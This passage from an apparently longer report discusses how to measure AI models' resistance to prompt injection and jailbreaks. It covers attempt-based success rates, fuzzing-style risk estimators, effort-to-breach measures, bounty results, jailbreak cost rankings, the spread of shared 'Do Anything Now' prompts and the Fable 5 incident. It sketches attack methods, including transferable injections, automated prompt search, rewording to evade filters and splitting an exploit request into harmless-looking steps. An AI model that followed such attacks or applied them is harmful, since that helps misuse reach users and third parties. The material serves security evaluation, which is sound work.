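An attacker who has learned how a model fails may be able to use that knowledge on other tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a test of this by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to prompt injection. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, up from 11% for the best existing attack.

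The attackers no longer needed to adapt on the held-back tasks, because the new attack was by then fixed, like the old one. It also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which the red team had not used to develop it. Anyone who receives a copy of such an attack can expect to succeed about as often as its inventors until the developer responds.

CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating an attack. It chose five goals for the attacker, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. This increase of 23 percentage points was smaller than the 70 points added by the new attack.

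### Rates by number of attempts

Developers have begun to publish prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results. The right-hand column below shows what would happen if every attempt had the same chance:

| Attempts | Attack success rate | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
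|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

As with the repeated requests in the previous section, the actual rate is lower than the right-hand column, presumably because attacks succeed on the easy cases first.

The setting in which the model works can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives a success rate of zero after 200 attempts against a coding agent. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Additional safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

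Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports separate tests with adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and web browsing. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both Opus models reasoned at length before acting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, which must refer to the agent with safeguards on.

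If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes give a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such scenarios that this attacker could break. The figures without safeguards, 31.5% and 3.7%, are probably shares of all attempts, because neither corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 129. If so, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

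A model's result on one prompt injection test can be a poor guide to its result on another. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that attacks on Mythos 5 had the lowest success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But in a browser test reported in the later Opus 5 card, attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded 29.7% of the time, eight times the rate for Opus 5.

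The choice of attacks has a similar effect. Gray Swan found that attacks that break strong models tend to work on other models, while those that break weak models often don't. It published 95 attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen-3-VL-235B and failed on every closed model. A developer of a closed model could run all 95 without a failure and learn almost nothing about stronger attackers. Attacks selected because they transfer give a harder test, but they also go out of date. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, withholds some of the data for later tests and plans to add new scenarios every quarter.

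On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Both rates are much lower than the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after only ten attempts, but the difference measures the models' improvement only if the attacks were the same.

### When an adaptive search finds nothing

Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with human attackers on 29 scenarios. In nine of these, the program found no working attack after 800 queries each, but at least one human participant succeeded in each of them. The program's failure therefore gave little reason to think that these scenarios were safe.

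Software testers have long faced the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any cause a crash. In fuzzing, the residual risk is the probability that the next input would reveal a new error. *STADS* (2018) estimates an upper limit on this risk with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It treats each path that inputs can take through the program as a species. A crash caused by an undiscovered error would appear as a new path, so the chance of such a crash is at most the chance of finding a new path.

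The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while they were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. To see why it works, suppose that every input independently takes path i with probability p_i. After n inputs, the expected chance that the next one takes a new path is

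Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

The expected number of paths seen exactly once is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n − 1), and dividing it by n gives

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n − 1).

On average, the estimate equals the chance of a discovery one input earlier, so it is very slightly too high. In an example in *STADS*, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day.

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the absence of failures, while this estimate also uses the number of paths that have appeared only once. If there are many such paths, much of the program is probably still unexplored, even if nothing has crashed. A red team could try counting kinds of jailbreak or harmful reply in the same way. However, a language model has no obvious equivalent of a program's paths, and the estimate would depend on how finely the team sorted its results.

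The derivation assumes that inputs are independent, but most modern fuzzers violate that assumption by design. A greybox fuzzer keeps each input that reaches new code and makes variants of it, much as the search program of Nasr and colleagues keeps promising prompts. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting estimation error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign, so estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops the campaign when the estimate falls below the permitted level may have needed to run it orders of magnitude longer.

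Attacks on language models can improve in the same way. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, its early prompts all failed and scored poorly. Midway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack. A developer who stopped the test early would have seen only failed attacks.

A hypothetical search shows how large the error can be. Suppose that an attacker must make three partial discoveries in sequence, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the next one. If the developer runs 1,000 separate searches of 10 attempts each, there is an 89% chance that none succeeds. If none does and the developer treats the 10,000 attempts as independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% per attempt. That bound implies that a search of 1,000 attempts would succeed at most 26% of the time, but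 its true chance of success is 99.7%. The estimate is too low because a long search can build on its partial discoveries, and the short searches usually end before making all three. The developer can validly conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of 10-attempt searches succeed, but this gives no bound for longer searches.

Correcting for adaptive bias has proved difficult. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, presented in April 2026, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing on eight widely used programs, repeating each 24-hour campaign 20 times. An estimator called Reset underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by about 2,600. The other two, which combine separate estimates for each input the fuzzer has kept, overestimated it. The established version was typically too high by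 a factor of about 70, and Lee and Böhme's improved version by about 33. An overestimate wastes testing time, but an underestimate can lead a tester to release software that still has easily found errors.

Lee and Böhme's improvement addresses a problem similar to that of paraphrased prompts. An input that enters a rarely visited part of a program may reach a thousand new pieces of code at once. The usual Good-Turing calculation counts each piece separately, so it can give an estimated probability above 1. Lee and Böhme count the input once. This reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value when inputs were independent, but helped much less on some programs when the fuzzing was adaptive.

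Some researchers hope that adaptive bias becomes negligible late in a campaign, when feedback can do little more to help find new program elements. One proposed sign is that the number of elements seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They define the bias at a given step as the number of new elements that the next input adds in a greybox campaign, minus the number it adds in a campaign without feedback. If the proposal is right, estimates from the two kinds of campaign should agree when the two counts are equal. They published the plan before they had results, and they note that the bias might level off or even grow again. Attacks on language models do not yet have a comparable stopping rule to test.

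### What an attack success rate describes

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the residual risk estimated from a fuzzing campaign applies to an attacker whose resources are similar to or fewer than the tester's and whose fuzzer is of similar or lower efficiency. An attack success rate needs the same kind of condition, because it depends on the attacker, the budget, the model, the set of goals and the judge. For example, one attacker had a success rate of 0% against GPT-5 Mini, while another had 75%.

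A developer can still certify such a rate by counting each complete search as one test, if it fixes the attacker and the budget in advance and draws scenarios at random. But a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires 4,603 tests without a failure, which is about 920,000 attempts at 200 attempts per search.

The searches must also be independent, so the attacker has to start each one with the same knowledge. An attacker that keeps learning from one scenario to the next breaks this condition, as the red team did when it developed its attacks for CAISI. The developer could instead train the attacker first, freeze it and then run it on fresh scenarios, as CAISI did with the finished attacks. The bound would then apply to the frozen attacker.

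A bound obtained this way also holds for the same attacker with a smaller budget, because any search that succeeds within 100 attempts also succeeds within 200. It may not hold for a different attacker that succeeds less often overall, because that attacker may use other methods and break scenarios that the stronger one could not. The condition in *Assurances in Software Testing* works best when attackers use similar tools and differ mainly in how long they run them.

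Attackers also improve while a released model stays the same. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model, because the original was no longer the strongest available. Franco therefore describes the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 results as a comparison of target-attacker pairs. Some of the increase from 5.0% to 8.8% under tree search may come from the better attacker. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much, but Franco has not yet done this.

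## Human red teams, bounties and competitions: effort to the first failure

An attack success rate is measured with a fixed budget. A tester can instead let the attacker continue until the first failure and record the hours or dollars spent. Security researchers proposed such a measure in the early 1990s, and some red teams testing AI models now report their results this way.

### Effort in place of demands

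Around 1990, official security ratings described the safeguards built into a computer system. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that these ratings did not show how well the system would resist an attack. They wanted a measure of behaviour in use, like the failure rates of reliability engineering, but saw two obstacles to borrowing those rates directly. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so time without a breach is poor evidence of security. Attackers also abandon failed methods and invent new ones, so there is never a fixed operational profile.

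Their proposal was to count effort instead of time or demands. Effort here includes an attacker's working hours, money, skill and experience. If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system survives an effort of e. The hazard rate h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, is the chance of a breach per unit of further effort if the system has survived so far.

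In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ. Then R(e) = e^(−λe), and the average effort to a breach is 1/λ. If attackers spend a total effort T without a breach, setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/T, which is the rule of three. For example, 300 hours without a breach would show with 95% confidence that a breach takes at least 100 hours on average.

Littlewood and colleagues had reasons to doubt that the hazard is constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the hazard as effort grows, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. These effects might cancel out, but nobody knew. If the hazard rises and the 300 hours consist of many short attempts, the bound of 100 hours can be far too optimistic, for the same reason that short automated searches were misleading in the previous section. Some systems might also survive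 unlimited effort, in which case R(e) would never fall to zero.

If the hazard were constant and the same for every attacker, only the total effort would matter, so 1,000 people working for an hour each would also be as dangerous as one person working for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption very naive. Real attackers differ in ability and may learn from each other.

Owners usually want to know how long a system will last, which depends on both how much effort a breach takes and how quickly attackers put in that effort. If a breach takes 1,000 hours of work on average, one hobbyist working five hours a week would need about four years, while 1,000 people each working an hour a day would need about a day. Littlewood and colleagues treat the two separately because the effort required depends mainly on the system, while the rate of attack depends mainly on its surroundings.

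### Thirteen students and a computer network

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, describe a first attempt to collect the necessary data. They let 13 final-year computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attack a network of 22 workstations and a file server that others were using for ordinary work. The students had normal user accounts, worked alone and reported their hours and successes. Over seven weeks, they sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches.

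The students broke in easily, but their effort was hard to measure. Nine tried the same well-known method of taking over a workstation, and all succeeded. Some did it immediately, while at least one took much longer because they first had to work out the procedure from manuals. In another attack, a publicly available program ran on all 22 workstations for about 24 hours and guessed seven passwords. That took about 528 machine-hours but very little human time, and Olovsson and colleagues had no way to convert one into the other. They also did not know how to count the work of writing the program. Many students left out the time they spent planning.

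Four years later, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed because they don't yet know enough. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they have to invent new ones in the innovative phase, and success is rare again. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would with a constant hazard.

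This finding supports using the simple formula while known methods still work. It does not extend to the innovative phase, which attackers enter when a system resists all known methods, so the formula is least trustworthy for the best-defended systems.

### One classifier, measured both ways

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied both kinds of measure to the same AI system. The system was meant to continue short stories without any character being injured. One model proposed the next sentence, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence that seemed to involve an injury. The system failed if the classifier let an injury through.

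They then tried to improve the classifier by adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Contractors first wrote such inputs by hand, and a language model paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The results before and after all three rounds were:

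| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after the training, but the failure rate on random samples did not change. The random test could hardly have detected an improvement, because two misses in 2,447 injuries give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The true rate could have halved undetected. That estimate required 100,033 random text samples, each labelled by at least two people. The time needed to find a failure was measured much more precisely. With the tool, its 95% interval was 12 to 14 minutes before training and 24 to 29 minutes after.

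The team also estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier would cost about $10,000 by labelling random samples, but about $8 if a contractor searched for it with the tool. Part of the difference arose because contractors could write the story's next sentence themselves, including sentences the first model would hardly ever have produced.

In a follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler wrote that the team's first account of the project had been too positive. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Ziegler suspected that much of the doubling came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks, which would give little protection against attackers who used a different one.

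The failures also differed in seriousness. Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had been hurt the day before. After the paper appeared, a member of the team searched for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In it, a character's eyes explode and he dies, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. The average of 26 minutes per failure therefore describes these contractors and the kind of failure they looked for.

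### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts have found one in every system they have tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every system the same result, but the time required varies widely. For requests about biological misuse, one model took 10 minutes to break, and another released six months later took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

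Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives further comparisons from the same team, which he leads:

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The kind of request mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Developers have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, sometimes adding filters that cover only that topic, so a figure for biological misuse is a poor guide to the model's behaviour on other topics.

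If each figure comes from a single search, luck may account for some of the 40-fold difference. Suppose the time to a jailbreak is exponentially distributed and the two models are equally hard to break. The chance that the newer model takes at least 42 times as long as the older one (seven hours versus ten minutes) is then 1/(1 + 42), or 2.3%. The newer model is therefore very probably harder to break, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the average times runs from about 1 to about 1,600.

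The two times also measure different kinds of work. The experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes covered finding and applying it but not inventing it. They had to develop their own attack for the newer model. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first test ended in the standard phase and the second in the innovative phase. The newer model's resistance to the public attack is an improvement, but if someone published the new attack, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

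Davies calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because an expert's hour can include a lot of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes members of the team asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. Someone without that algorithm could spend as many hours and fail. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

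The same problem affects comparisons over time. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request about cyberattacks that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

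Safeguards and attacks could both have improved, even though six hours is close to the seven hours for the earlier model. Davies said in 2025 that whenever developers made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The topic was also different.

### Thousands of hours without a success

Anthropic has had much larger groups of people attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check users' messages to a model and the model's replies. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a first bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

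If the hazard were constant, 3,000 hours without a success would mean that such a jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours on average, with 95% confidence. A safer calculation treats each participant as one test. Since none of the 183 people succeeded, the upper bound is 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed with a similar effort, about 16 hours each. This bound assumes that participants work independently and resemble later attackers, but not that the hazard is constant. It doesn't apply to someone who works on the problem for 500 hours. If 100,000 similar people tried, the bound would allow up to 1,600 successes.

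In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version of the classifiers to the public for a week, with eight questions. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests, so the two programmes tested different systems. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. One success in 3,700 hours is compatible with both bounds from the first programme, but the participants found it within days. An automated method later also succeeded against the classifiers.

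Large groups have another advantage over small red teams when skill varies. Suppose that 1% of skilled attackers would think of the right idea within a day and the others never would. A team of ten has a 10% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of 183 has an 84% chance. This difference is not visible in total hours, so a developer who reports them should also report how many people took part and how long each worked.

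### A price for each model

Money offers a way to add human and machine effort together. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, uses it in a public ranking of safeguards that it launched in July 2026. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a program that recombines them. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, with requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker with their program would have to spend to find one:

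| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 |

An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. All four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, so the comparison avoids several of the problems with the British figures, such as attackers improving between one model and the next.

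The dollar amounts assume an attacker who makes little effort and already has FAR.AI's program, so they leave out the cost of developing it. For some models, an expert who learned from the successful attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI describes its results as a floor and does not certify the two strongest models as secure.

The figure of $14,000 has the same limits as any result from a search that found no jailbreak. If every dollar spent has the same chance of success, a tester would have to spend about $42,000 without finding a jailbreak to show, with 95% confidence, that the average cost of finding one is at least $14,000. That result would apply only to attacks that the program can assemble. It would give no estimate for a new kind of attack, which might cost more to invent or might take someone only an afternoon to think of.

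A model can fail on individual requests even if it has no universal jailbreak. Franco's tree search broke about 5% of requests on Fable 5. Getting a single answer may therefore take much less effort than finding a method that works for a whole domain.

### Attacks that work on other models

Competitions show how much one person's successful attack can help against other targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where people competed for prize money by making AI agents break their rules. In one example, an attacker got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. This average is not a typical user's chance of success, because participants chose their own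 targets and could reuse attacks that had worked.

Successful attacks often worked on other models and tasks too. An attacker can therefore develop a method on one model and use it on another with almost no extra effort, which weakens any measure of effort that treats each model separately. Gray Swan found that attacks on strong models transfer best, so an attack that took a lot of effort to find on a well-defended model may make several others easy to break. Practising on a weak model is a less reliable way to save effort.

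Buyers also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. Using attacks from the competition, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards.

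Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some weaknesses, once exploited, allow many more breaches with little effort, so they defined the effort to a breach only for the first use of each weakness. They also pointed out that an attacker can sell knowledge gained from failed attempts, which saves the buyer from repeating them. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, the expert's work comes to about 25 seconds per user.

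## Observation: shared prompts and attacks on deployed models

An expert's jailbreak affects a deployed model mainly because other people copy the jailbreak, so its effect depends on how widely it spreads and how soon the developer blocks it. There is a detailed record of this process from ChatGPT's first year.

### A year of shared prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' labels. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days.

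Many of the prompts were variants of each other. Grouping them by wording produced 131 families, so a test set made from the whole collection might count as closer to 131 independent prompts than 1,405. About nine in ten families were small, shared by two accounts and lasting 42 days on average. The 11 largest were shared by 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. These usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites about 23 days later. One family took more than three months to leave Discord because users asked each other not to post it publicly, where developers might notice it.

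Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families by combining them with 390 forbidden questions. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time with the prompts and 41.0% without them. The 41.0% is high because the list included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the best prompt reached 100%. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

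Jailbreaks from the smaller families worked nearly as well, at 64.4%. In the selective-copying model, growth depends on how strongly users prefer prompts that work. Users seem to have had only a weak preference for the more effective jailbreaks among those already posted, although people probably posted the more promising ones to begin with.

OpenAI's updates eventually had a large effect:

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
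|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the blocked jailbreaks, so the new safeguard was apparently triggered by the jailbreak text, whatever the question. This made it fragile, and altering 10% of the words in the most effective prompt raised that prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The less widely shared prompts also kept more of their effect, as one would expect if OpenAI had mainly blocked the prompts it had seen most.

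### Attacks without a denominator

To estimate how much hostile use raises the overall failure rate, a developer needs to know what share of traffic comes from people trying to cause failures. Nobody outside the companies knows this share. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Judging by its percentages, they were about a quarter of some 900 users. Many were curious or wanted entertainment, but 85 of the men wanted information that the chatbot had refused to give.

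A quarter of users may still send very little hostile traffic. If each of them makes one attempt in every 1,000 messages, and all users send the same number of messages, 0.025% of messages are hostile. That is slightly above the 0.02% at which hostile users caused as many failures as everyone else in the earlier example.

Jailbreak attempts may look much like other traffic. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats and did not become more complex over time. The paper presents this as a sign that safeguards are improving and that there is no escalating arms race. That interpretation is generous because simple prompts are also easy to copy, and skilled attackers have good reason to avoid conversations that researchers can collect.

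Developers can see far more, but they publish mostly counts and selected cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 onwards, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A number of bans can't be converted into a share of traffic without knowing how many messages those accounts sent and how many attackers went undetected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* does give a rate, reporting that the model's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. But this rate includes harmless requests that the filters stopped by mistake and excludes every attack that got past them.

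Some attempts are barely recorded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and the system did not record flagged exchanges for review. A failure rate measured with the filters on would not apply to that traffic.

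The number of publicly known jailbreaks is the product of three unknowns: the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the share of successes that somebody makes public. Ten known jailbreaks could come from 100 attempts if 10% succeeded and every success became public. They could also come from a million attempts if 1% succeeded and one success in 1,000 became public. A new bounty programme can raise the count even if the model doesn't change.

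People who profit from a jailbreak also have a reason to keep it private. The security firm Bitsight found jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 in direct messages and marketplace-style conversations as well as on open forums. Much of the early material didn't work. A collection of public prompts may therefore include many that don't work and miss some of the best attacks. Even fewer cases reach the news, and the most prominent one so far involved a jailbreak that many experts considered minor.

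### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. The underlying model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the general public. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). However, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal.

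On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

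According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its answers into test scripts in several manual steps.

How serious this was is still disputed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that outside experts agreed in an open letter that other leading models had the same issue. A US official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests.

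The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### What the 99% is a rate of

The 99% is the share of attempts using this one technique that were blocked, not the share of all attacks or of all attempts to misuse Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic does not report how many attempts the figure is based on or what range of code they covered. If every test attempt was blocked, 299 independent attempts would be needed to show with 95% confidence that the classifier blocks over 99%. Repeated attempts on a few pieces of code would be weaker evidence because they are not independent.

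Even for this technique, a 1% chance of getting through would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities anyway, but it means that the 99% measures how often Fable 5 is kept from answering, not how often an attacker gets no help.

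If a share w of successful attacks use the technique, the classifier reduces the total number of successful attacks by a fraction 0.99w. When w is 5%, the total falls by about 5%, or by less if attackers switch to other techniques.

The new classifier may be less effective against variants of the technique. In 2023, small changes of wording restored much of a blocked prompt's effect. However, Anthropic says that the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, and a filter that recognises behaviour should catch more rewordings than one that recognises a particular text. The extra blocks on ordinary coding also suggest that it covers more than the original prompts. Measuring the success rate on variants still requires a separate test, preferably with variants written by people who had no part in training the classifier. CNAS recommends that the US government routinely reproduce each reported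 jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry.

### One prompt, several models

Testing across the industry matters because different companies' models often fail on the same prompts. Suppose that models A and B fail on prompt x with probabilities f_A(x) and f_B(x). If both receive the same prompt and sample their replies separately, the chance that both fail is

Σ p(x) f_A(x) f_B(x) = q_A q_B + Cov(f_A, f_B),

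where the covariance measures how far the two models have trouble with the same prompts. If each fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the covariance is zero, both fail on 1 in a million. If they always fail on exactly the same prompts, both fail on 1 in 1,000, and a second model adds no protection.

A prompt from September 2025 shows how strongly failures can coincide. A researcher had written it to generate fictional records of misbehaving AI agents for training monitoring software. With minor changes, it became a universal jailbreak. Making it work reliably on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without adjusting it to any of them.

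The researcher later tried the refined prompt with 179 harmful requests on a larger set of models. Of the 21 models tested without extended reasoning, 17 gave at least one fully harmful answer. Several open models, and Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, complied nearly every time. Newer Anthropic models never complied, so the 95% upper bound on their failure rate for similar requests with this prompt is about 1.7%.

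All the prompt's ingredients had already appeared in published research, and another jailbreaker independently arrived at a similar idea. Developers who train models on similar text and in similar ways can leave the same gaps. The models' weaknesses still differed. Removing one ingredient cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but only halved it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 47%. A prompt that combines several tricks can therefore work on models with different weaknesses.

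A company that uses one developer's model as a backup for another's should not multiply their certified failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. The newer Anthropic models show that failures don't always coincide, but the company would have to measure the overlap on both hostile and ordinary prompts.

### Publishing or withholding a working jailbreak

Publishing a working jailbreak saves later attackers the effort of finding it, but keeping it secret leaves other developers unaware that their models may have the same weakness, and customers unaware that a safeguard has already failed. The researcher who found the September 2025 prompt published its success rates and a general description but withheld the text. This delays attackers, but other people can find the same idea independently.

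People who find a jailbreak often can't report it privately to the developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for such reports. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing even jailbreaks that have been fixed, unless the company consents. The developers also grade the severity of the findings themselves, using unpublished criteria. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, the only response was automated.

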